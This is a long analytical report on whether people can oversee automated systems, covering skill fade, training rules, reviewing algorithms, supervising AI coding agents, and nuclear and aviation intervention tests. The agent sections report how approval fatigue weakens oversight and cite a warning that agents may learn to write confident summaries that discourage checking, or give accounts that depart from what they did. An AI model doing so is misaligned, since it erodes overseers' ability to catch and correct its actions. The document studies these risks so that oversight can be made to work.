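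An organisation can avoid the worst of the drop by setting a minimum detection rate, such as half of all errors, for when the checker fails. In the illustration, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one. Staff can also flag more work as doubtful during a failure. If they wrongly flag 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent, detection with the best checker rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. The extra flags do little harm if the work can wait.

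### Training that arrives too late

An organisation may plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Gan and Gan give a simple example of why this may not be enough. Suppose that the job requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training starts to help four periods after the failure. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To stay at 1 or above until the training takes effect, they have to start at

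1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The reserve needed grows quickly if skills fade faster or training takes longer. The starting level would have to be 1.95 with a 20 per cent loss per period, and 3.19 with a 10 per cent loss and a delay of 12 periods.

The calculation assumes that no earlier training is about to take effect and that staff regain no skill by doing the work by hand during the failure. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic for a long failure, but an organisation can't rely on people relearning a job through mistakes that harm someone.

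A pilot or driver has to intervene within seconds or minutes, so there is no time to retrain first. Their readiness depends on how far their skill falls between practice sessions. By the same arithmetic, a pilot who loses 10 per cent of a skill each month and practises it every three months has to finish each session at 1.372 times the required level to still meet that level at the next one. Nobody knows the true monthly loss for most of these skills, and it will differ between skills such as steering and diagnosis.

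### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set the required amount of practice themselves. The US rules for reactor operators are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (10 CFR part 55, 1987), and those for airline pilots are in its *Pilot qualification* section (14 CFR 121.439). The table compares the two as they stood in July 2026.

| | Power reactor operators | Airline pilots |
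|---|---|---|
| Recent work required | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days |
| What counts | Holding a shift position that requires a licence and carrying out its duties | Takeoffs and landings in the aircraft or an approved simulator |
| After a lapse | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant and shift handovers | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a simulated engine failure and an approach in the lowest visibility conditions the airline may use |
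| Regular tests and drills | An operating test every year, a written exam in each programme of up to two years, and a list of manoeuvres and faults to rehearse | None in this rule, though airlines must train and check pilots under others |

Reactor operators must work 56 or 60 hours a quarter, but a quiet shift spent watching a steady plant counts in full. This keeps them familiar with the plant and its current condition, which Bainbridge thought took time to learn, but gives them little practice with faults. Required rehearsals are meant to provide that practice. Operators must perform or take part in rehearsals of 12 kinds of event every year, including large coolant leaks and losses of electrical power, and 15 more every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction, where these apply to their plant. A plant can follow a different programme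 if the NRC approves its analysis of what the job requires.

The airline rule requires much less. A pilot could satisfy it in one simulator session, and it has no requirement for hours or flying by hand. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely restore their landing record in a simulator. This practice is better than nothing, but the need for it shows how little flying some of them do in the aircraft. The wording for smaller charter and commuter operators is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications*, a captain who carries passengers must have made the takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

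Gan and Gan would require enough practice for operators to reach a set standard of performance, and test whether they do. Hours are easier to count, but two operators can work the same number of shifts and keep very different amounts of skill.

### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, has mostly relied on encouragement. Its 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, urged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights.

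Auditors then tried to find out whether airlines had done so. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to tell how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its own managers said its pilots rarely or never encountered.

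Asking pilots how often they fly by hand is a poor substitute for testing their skills. The auditors described a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 80 per cent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But the pilots' average scores on basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard.

The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to practise. The FAA agreed and pointed to a training rule it had already issued. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

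That rule, which the auditors expected to bind airlines from 2019, requires simulator training in flying by hand through departures, arrivals, stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the failure that began the Air France 447 accident. According to Werfelman (2017), another FAA safety alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017), advised airlines to encourage manual flying and have crews weigh the risks in deciding when to do it. With its *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2021), the FAA set out to ask airlines how they had put this advice into practice.

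The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is the most detailed guidance, though it has no legal force. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. The captain should decide when, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. Long-haul flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest, and the guidance recommends that airlines make sure all of these pilots regularly get time at the controls.

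The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless "validated scientific evidence" supports them. The advice is sound, because a tired crew short of its quota at the end of the month might fly by hand in bad weather to make up the hours. But evidence for a quota can come only from recording how much pilots fly by hand and comparing that with how well they perform. The two airlines that analysed autopilot use show that the recording is practical. A rule requiring airlines to record manual flying, without setting a minimum, would avoid that danger and supply the missing evidence.

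### What simulators can and can't preserve

A simulator lets people practise emergencies too dangerous to create in a real plant or aircraft. There is good evidence that this can work. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011) in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. But the exercise has to resemble the job. The nuclear rules require a simulator to reproduce how the plant behaves and to have similar controls.

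The greater difficulty is that people in simulators know something is about to happen. According to the DOT auditors' summary, a 2013 NASA study gave airline pilots abnormal events both in the scripted form they knew from training and in a less predictable form. The study found that what pilots learn in scripted drills may not carry over well to real flights. The FAA now accepts that familiar exercises, such as landing by hand with one engine out, may not reveal a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends surprises, including instrument failures and distracting changes to air traffic control instructions.

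Pilots can also spend a simulator session using the automation instead of flying by hand. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" in tests, to avoid a mistake that would count against them. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed stated how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. Instructors can simply switch the autopilot off, but they can't easily reproduce the six uneventful hours that may come before a real failure, because each session takes crews and expensive equipment out of service.

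### Doing some of the real work by hand

Scheduled manual work keeps up everyday skills with little extra effort when the work has to happen anyway. A pilot who flies an approach by hand on a clear day deals with real wind, traffic and radio calls, and the flight takes no longer. In other jobs, manual work reduces output. A reviewer who checks every tenth file without the software may spend far longer on that file than on the other nine. In the model, an organisation whose checker keeps improving stops routine practice entirely but still pays for some training, because practice costs more than a modest amount of training.

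People also can't always practise manual skills in the conditions where they most need them. Airlines have to use the autopilot at high altitudes where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below one another. The Air France co-pilots had never practised manual handling at high altitude. Because pilots can't practise this on ordinary flights, they have to do it in a simulator.

Even plentiful manual work may not be enough to keep a skill. If AI made the Polish endoscopists search less actively, the hundreds of colonoscopies they still did without it did not prevent this. They would also have needed to know how many growths they were missing. Ordinary work also teaches people little about recognising faults, because it contains few of them.

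### Drills with hidden faults

Unannounced drills with hidden faults can supply this missing experience. Four drills a year would give an operator 40 faults to handle in ten years, or two of each kind if there are 20 kinds. A very reliable machine might produce only one fault in that time. Operators also learn from drills what they missed, and in Mackworth's experiments that sort of feedback helped people keep watch.

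How easily people can practise depends heavily on the job. A reviewer who handles 200 files a day could check two with planted errors in about 1 per cent of their time. Someone would have to remove any errors the reviewer missed before a wrong decision reached a real person. Nobody should plant a fault in an airliner carrying passengers, so pilots have to practise with hidden faults in a simulator, where they already expect trouble. Frequent drills could also lead people to mistake a real failure for a drill, so reviewers should treat every suspected error as genuine until told otherwise.

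Operators can use drills to practise only the faults that designers have imagined. Gan and Gan make the same point about planted errors, which measure only how well people detect those kinds of error. Bainbridge proposed teaching operators general strategies for handling unforeseen faults, and drills can help with this if designers keep changing them. An operator who has seen the same 20 faults many times may have learned to recognise the drills rather than to diagnose the plant.

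### Why private drivers have no comparable rules

Most drivers pass a test once, driving by hand throughout. They can then buy a car with conditional automation and have a duty to take over from it without ever having practised doing so.

One reason is that private drivers have no employer. The airline rule forbids an airline to use a pilot who has lapsed, so the airline keeps the records and pays for the simulator. The nearest equivalent for a private driver is the car maker, which sells its product on the promise of less driving.

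The number of people who need practice also matters. If 10 million people used such cars and each had one supervised hour of practice a year, they would need about 6,700 full-time instructors, assuming each taught 1,500 hours a year. A reactor crew or an airline pilot can endanger hundreds of people or more, which justifies spending much more on each operator than on each driver.

Drivers may also need less practice, at least for now. If the automation works only on motorways, they still steer, brake and judge gaps themselves on other roads. But they don't practise taking over from the automation, or driving in the conditions that made it hand back control. The case for not giving them extra practice will weaken as cars become able to drive themselves for more of each journey.

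The car could provide some of this practice without an instructor. It could issue a practice transition demand on a quiet, straight road soon after purchase, and again after a long gap. In experiments, drivers take over about a second faster the second time than the first, but nobody knows whether that improvement would last for three months. The car could also apply a version of the 90-day rule by disabling automated driving for anyone who hasn't recently driven by hand, but it would need to be able to tell the members of a household apart.

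Practice demands carry some risk because each one requires the driver to take over on a real road, and drivers who learn that most demands are exercises may respond less urgently. A trial would have to show that practice prevents more bad takeovers than it causes. Until then, car makers should assume that the person answering a transition demand has never done it before.

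## Whether people can check decisions made by algorithms and AI agents

A benefits claim can wait, so a person reviewing an algorithm's recommendation on it doesn't need fast reactions. The reviewer is more likely to lack time for each case, because there are many more files to get through, or to lack information, because the file may hold little beyond what the algorithm used. The reviewer also sees the recommendation from the start, and agreeing with it takes less effort than working out an answer. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list similar limits in *Better together?*, a legal analysis of oversight and fairness: reviewers may rely too heavily on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it.

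### 144 seconds per case

A reviewer who gets 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has 144 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can finish only 48, and checking all 200 would take more than four shifts.

The reviewer can check 48 cases properly and pass the other 152 unread, or give every case about a quarter of the time it needs. If the 48 are chosen at random, even a perfect reviewer will find only 24 per cent of the errors on average. A reviewer who knows where the algorithm tends to make mistakes can do better. If half the errors are in the 48 riskiest-looking files, checking those files perfectly will catch half the errors, which is still too few to meet a duty to catch 90 per cent.

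*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops examined how people experienced the work, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

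### Green's argument

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the best-known case against relying on people to check algorithms' decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial American risk-assessment tools. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasise a person's discretion to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

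Green argues that these policies depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies also give governments a reason to adopt inaccurate or biased algorithms. For example, Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if there is "meaningful human review". If the review doesn't work, the condition offers false reassurance, and the agency and the software's vendor can blame the front-line employee who approved the result.

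The argument therefore has an empirical premise about reviewers and a political premise about what the policies do. The empirical premise is that reviewers both accept bad recommendations and reject good ones.

### Do reviewers accept bad recommendations?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured automation bias in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. Expertise therefore helped, but not enough to make these radiologists a dependable check on the suggestions.

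People can be better at checking an algorithm's recommendations in an ordinary workplace. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answered calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. An algorithm scored each case for risk, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

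The Allegheny staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, which is good evidence against the claim that reviewers simply rubber-stamp what they see. The staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with other records, whereas a reviewer who sees only a score and a summary has nothing to check the score against. The finding doesn't show that the staff caught most of the wrong scores, and an agency would need to know what share its own staff catch before relying on them as a safeguard.

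### Do reviewers reject good ones?

Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Even when shown an algorithm's prediction, participants were less accurate than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and seeing its advice raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges, who may know things about a case that the algorithm doesn't. But the result undermines the assumption that a person's adjustments will make an algorithm fairer.

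Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better. So Green is right that human review does not reliably improve an algorithm's decisions, though the outcome depends heavily on how good the algorithm is.

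### When overrides do more harm than good

In this worked example, an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors but overrides 3 per cent of the correct outputs. The second column shows the same reviewer's results with a worse algorithm.

| | Algorithm wrong in 1% of cases | Algorithm wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 10 | 100 |
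| Errors corrected | 6 | 60 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | about 30 | 27 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 17% | 69% |
| Wrong decisions after review | about 34 | 67 |

Review more than triples the number of wrong decisions with the better algorithm, because only about 6 of the 36 overrides are right, but reduces it by a third with the worse one. This reviewer would leave the number unchanged if the algorithm were wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time. To reduce wrong decisions with the better algorithm, the reviewer would have to wrongly override fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct outputs, which is hard to do with 144 seconds per case.

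This is awkward for policies that rely on human review, because reviewers contribute most when the algorithm is poor, and an agency should hesitate to use a poor algorithm at all.

Counting errors equally can be misleading, though. If each of the algorithm's mistakes does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful override, this reviewer still does more good than harm. That could easily be true if the algorithm's errors cut off someone's benefits and a wrongful override only pays for an extra month. Treating an override as a request for a second look instead of a final decision also helps. A colleague who spent ten minutes on each of the 36 overrides could recheck them all in six hours, and most of the wrongful ones would then cause only a delay.

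Review may also have purposes other than reducing errors. Corrêa and colleagues say that review keeps a person accountable and brings empathy to decisions. In their example, a teacher learns that a student who keeps doing badly has an undiagnosed health problem or is caring for siblings. An algorithm that applied the grading rules perfectly would miss this. They conclude that human review, despite its limits, still seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. But a conversation about someone's home life takes longer than 144 seconds, so a government that values review for its empathy has to pay for more of reviewers' time.

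### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Green's political premise is harder to test. The policies make human review a condition of using some algorithms, but an agency might have adopted the same algorithms without the policies, perhaps with no review. To show that the policies increase the use of bad systems, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without such policies.

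The more modest claim is convincing. A rule that only requires a reviewer to be present gives an agency no reason to find out whether the reviewer catches mistakes. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before adopting the algorithm. He does not want governments to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide alone.

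### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands, editing files or using other software. Its supervisor has to check both the finished work and the actions the agent took to produce it. An agent writing code, for example, may run a command that deletes data or exposes a password, and the finished code would not show it.

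Many agents ask for permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents push people out of the loop, and describe how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 500 is dangerous. In a five-day week, its supervisor would see one dangerous request and 499 harmless ones. This resembles the task in vigilance experiments, except that the supervisor also has other work to do.

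*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

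Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who were not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These findings suggest that making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, may do little by itself, though they don't show that awareness causes carelessness.

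The survey relied on what volunteers said about themselves and did not record whether the approved actions caused harm. Approving quickly can be sensible if the agent is confined to a test environment where it can't damage anything. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy added more safeguards to compensate.

### Too much to read

In the same survey, 69 per cent of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Agents had reduced the workload of 83 per cent, yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

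Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about why reviewing an agent's work is so hard. The developers knew less about code they had not written, and one needed a long time just to change a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have altered something else.

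Some developers still read every line of serious work, but many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts fail when the agent departs from its plan or makes a mistake that the tests don't cover, which is when supervision matters most.

The developers interviewed rarely watched agents work. Most had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly, leaving little to watch. When they did spot a problem partway through, redirecting the agent often failed, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Stopping these agents worked more reliably than overriding them. The interviews took place in mid-2025, mostly with Microsoft employees. It also gets harder to keep splitting up the work as people give agents longer jobs.

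In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers using agents on their own projects, then applied what they learned to discussions on Reddit. They found that developers had begun to put more work into planning, hand some of the checking to other agents, and turn repeated corrections into standing instructions. Better planning can prevent mistakes that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. Having one agent check another saves time, but the person then has to know when the checker has failed. Bainbridge described a similar problem for operators who rely on alarms to monitor other alarms.

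Supervisors also get less practice, since they spend less time writing code. Programmers who delegate whole tasks while learning can end up less able to find errors, as the experiment on coding assistants found. Some developers seem to recognise this risk. About half of those Wu and colleagues surveyed chose to work without an agent when they wanted to practise a skill or understand a problem deeply.

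### Will people adapt?

People may just need time to learn how to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more. This could be sensible, since users may spend their attention better by watching for trouble than by approving every step. But the records don't measure what share of the problems these users noticed.

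Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt enough. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and its supervisor has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also warn that weak supervision could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Their paper argues from other people's research and includes no experiment of its own that measures how supervisors change over months.

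### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers for longer than most studies do. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read and comment on at least five conversations a week for three months. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant in that time. If each interaction was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one, the required reviews would have covered about a fifth of them.

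The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. After two months, the researchers gave them a new interface that let them choose which conversations to read, save conversations for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive feedback on their reviews. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments.

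The tutors liked choosing what to read because they could concentrate on more interesting conversations, and sharing examples gave them a sense of community. They remained unsure whether their reviews mattered, which was reasonable because the assistant had changed only once in three months. They also disagreed about how it should behave and sometimes gave contradictory comments. An interface can show reviewers that they disagree, but somebody with authority over the course has to decide what counts as a good answer.

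The study measured the tutors' experience, not how many bad answers they caught, so it can't show that more satisfied reviewers are more accurate. Eight people using the new interface for about three weeks is also too small a test to settle which features work. The finding about impact is still useful to employers, because reviewers who never learn what happened to their corrections have little reason to look hard for the next error and no way to improve.

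### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some direct experimental evidence supports making people form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this, along with making people wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. In their experiment with 199 people, these measures reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an employer that chooses software by how much its staff like it may choose a design that does less to prevent overreliance. Judging a case independently also takes as long as doing the job, so the reviewer with 200 cases could do it for at most 48.

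Explanations take less effort but are less dependable. They can help if they point to something the reviewer can check, such as the payslip a refusal was based on. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase trust without improving judgement. An agent's account of its own reasoning has the same weakness. A diff is safer because it shows exactly what changed in a file. Wu and colleagues report that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, though these developers may just have been more careful.

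Sampling makes better use of a reviewer's limited time when the aim is to find out whether a system is working. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks 48 random cases a day has a 62 per cent chance of finding no errors on a given day, even with perfect checking. But if a faulty update raises the error rate to 10 per cent, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent. Sampling protects future applicants much better than it protects the 152 people whose files nobody checked that day.

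Planted errors can reveal whether reviewers are catching mistakes. Planting two a day would give 40 in a month of 20 shifts. A reviewer who caught 24 of them would have a measured catch rate of 60 per cent, give or take about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out a true rate of 90 per cent. The employer should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer overrides, because someone who expects planted errors may start seeing mistakes where there are none. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors could be given a break, a change of task or retraining. They caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better.

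The most promising change is for agents to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. No study here has compared the harm done under this arrangement with the harm done when agents ask more often, but research cited by Wu and colleagues finds that people pay less attention to warnings when they are repeated. Developers seem to want this change too. In the survey, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. If only five of the agent's 100 daily requests concerned such actions, a supervisor with 50 minutes a day for approvals could spend ten minutes on each instead of 30 seconds.

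The agent must then be unable to do serious damage with the other 95, because nobody will check them. Developers can block it from deleting certain files, withhold passwords from it and run it on a copy of the system. These limits work even when the supervisor is tired, but someone has to anticipate which actions could be dangerous. Steps that are harmless individually can also still cause harm together.

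## Testing in advance whether people can intervene, and planning for when they cannot

Some American nuclear power plants rely on workers' actions during a fire in place of fire barriers. NRC rules require plants to separate each safety system from its backup so that a single fire cannot destroy both. Plants can use a barrier that withstands fire for three hours or, if they add fire detectors and automatic sprinklers, a one-hour barrier or a clear gap of 20 feet. Many plants planned instead to send a worker to operate a valve or circuit breaker by hand if fire damaged the controls. The NRC (2005) proposed a regulation setting out when it would accept such plans, but withdrew it the following year. The criteria now appear in a 2007 NRC guide for staff who review plants' requests for exemptions.

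### What a plant has to show

The guide compares the time budget, which it calls the available time, with the time required to work out what to do, fetch keys and tools, walk to the equipment, operate it and check that the action worked.

The plant also has to show that nothing else would stop the worker:

- Instruments that the fire cannot damage must reveal the need for the action and confirm its result.
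- Heat, smoke, radiation, noise or darkness must not block the route or make the work impossible.
- The equipment must still work. An electrical fault caused by fire can jam a motorised valve so tightly that nobody can turn it by hand.
- Workers need written procedures, training and any radios or breathing apparatus the job requires.
- Each shift must have enough trained people without counting the fire brigade or control-room staff.

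A crew then demonstrates the action under conditions as realistic as the plant can safely arrange. The NRC says a plant should not rely on an action until a crew has done this. For complex actions, crews should repeat the demonstration periodically, which also shows whether a new locked door or a moved ladder has slowed the job.

One success is weak evidence, because a crew that would succeed only one time in five could still pass a single trial. The guide therefore calls for spare time instead of many trials. The spare time has to cover differences between crews and anything the demonstration left out, such as a stiff handwheel, water on the floor or a worker who starts on the far side of the plant.

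If the crew fails the test, the plant can shorten the route, store tools beside the valve or add staff, and then test again. It may also be able to show that it underestimated the available time. If neither works, it has to protect the equipment another way, such as by building the barrier.

### One action, minute by minute

Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014) applies these criteria to a plant in Kansas. A fire in one corridor could damage the cables to three valves that release steam from the steam generators. The valves might then open or close by themselves, and operators could not correct them from the control room. A worker would have to go to another part of the building and set them by hand.

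| Part of the timeline | Minutes | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detectors raise the alarm | 4 | Calculation |
| The control room works out what to do | 7 | Judgement, based on the procedure and on fire drills |
| The worker deals with three valves | 27 | Timed walk-throughs, at 9 minutes per valve |
| Allowance for delays | 26 | 15 for walking back to the control room if radios fail, 3 for instructions, 3 for locked doors, 2 for entering the radiation area, 3 for differences between people |
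| Total time required | 64 | |
| Time available | 200 | Calculation of how the reactor would behave |
| Margin | 136 | |

The company counts the time from the start of the fire, which is stricter than counting from the alarm. It assigns one worker on each shift to these actions, with no other emergency duties, and that worker carries a master key, a torch, a radio and wire cutters. Control room staff can check whether a valve has opened by reading pressure gauges that the fire would not affect.

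If only 60 minutes were available, the action would still be feasible, since the first three steps take 38 minutes. But it would no longer be reliable, because the allowance for delays brings the total to 64 minutes.

The seven minutes for diagnosis are the least certain part of the timeline. The company timed people walking to the valves and simulating the work, but it inferred the diagnosis time from the layout of the procedure and watching drills. Even so, diagnosis and the valve work could take 170 minutes, five times the planned 34, before the margin ran out. Chang considers it reasonable to assume that slow crews take up to twice the median on longer tasks, so this action has plenty of spare time.

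It is also an easy case, because the company's own analysis found that the reactor would remain in a safe, stable condition even if nobody touched the three valves. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation removed the need for some other actions. After a 2005 inspection, the NRC concluded that the plant's licence did not allow it to substitute manual actions for separation. The company then rerouted cables, moved instruments and added fire barriers, but kept manual actions where changing the plant would have cost too much or where there was enough time to carry them out. For the actions that matter most to safe shutdown, it now needs NRC approval for any change that reduces the margin by more than 10 per cent. A similar rule would be useful elsewhere, because an employer can easily use up a reviewer's spare time by adding a few files to each shift.

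### No credit for the first minutes

Reactor designers also use a simpler rule. They assume that operators will do nothing useful for a fixed period after a fault. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard that the NRC cites, sets minimum times to allow for operators' actions, but states that operators should in practice be able to act sooner. Germany's KTA 3501 standard generally requires automatic protection for the first 30 minutes.

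Suppose a fault would damage the reactor after 20 minutes and crews usually correct it in four. A demonstration would show a margin of 16 minutes, but under a 30-minute rule the designer would still have to automate the response. The rule avoids arguments about how fast a startled crew can think, but it adds automation, which can act at the wrong time and gives operators less practice.

The fixed period also doesn't show that people can act once it ends. An action needed at 31 minutes may be impossible in thick smoke, so the plant still has to test whether people can perform it. The ten-second wait that UN Regulation No. 157 gives drivers loosely resembles the nuclear rule, but it does not apply after a severe failure.

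### An untested assumption about pilots

Boeing relied on an intervention that it had not tested under the conditions pilots would face. The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. If that sensor was wrong, the pilots had to recognise that the tail was tilting when it should not and counter the movement with switches on the control column. If the movement kept recurring, they had to cut the power to the motor that tilted the tail.

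Boeing assumed that pilots would do this promptly. The US House transportation committee reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the assumed response time was four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it rated unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The lower rating required a less rigorous analysis of what could cause the failure.

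The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail's movement but not the faulty sensor that would cause it. In the accidents, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings began around take-off, before MCAS activated, and pointed to different procedures. Pilots had trained for a trim failure in which the tail moves continuously, but MCAS stopped when a pilot trimmed against it and could start again five seconds after the pilot let go.

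Three crews met this failure in service. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, had a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely. The next day, another crew flying the same aircraft did not cut the power, and it crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently restored the power, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

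A nuclear-style demonstration would probably have exposed the problem if it had included the other alarms and ordinary airline crews. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts from a failure would affect pilots' responses. It also asked the FAA to work with human-factors experts to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then to add those methods to its rules.

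Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It told the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes to airliners consider "realistic pilot response times". It also required manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience when they evaluate new airliners. This improves on relying on test pilots, but Congress left the FAA to decide what counts as realistic.

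Before the 737 MAX could return to service, the FAA required changes to its software rather than relying on pilots to react faster. Under the FAA's November 2020 directive, the software must compare two sensors, activate only once for each high reading, and never move the tail so far that pilots cannot counter it by pulling on the control column. These changes made the failure rarer, made it easier for pilots to intervene, and gave them more time to do so.

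### Checklists or experiments for AI oversight

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the nuclear demonstration. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers are adequately trained, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they spot bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override those outputs correctly.

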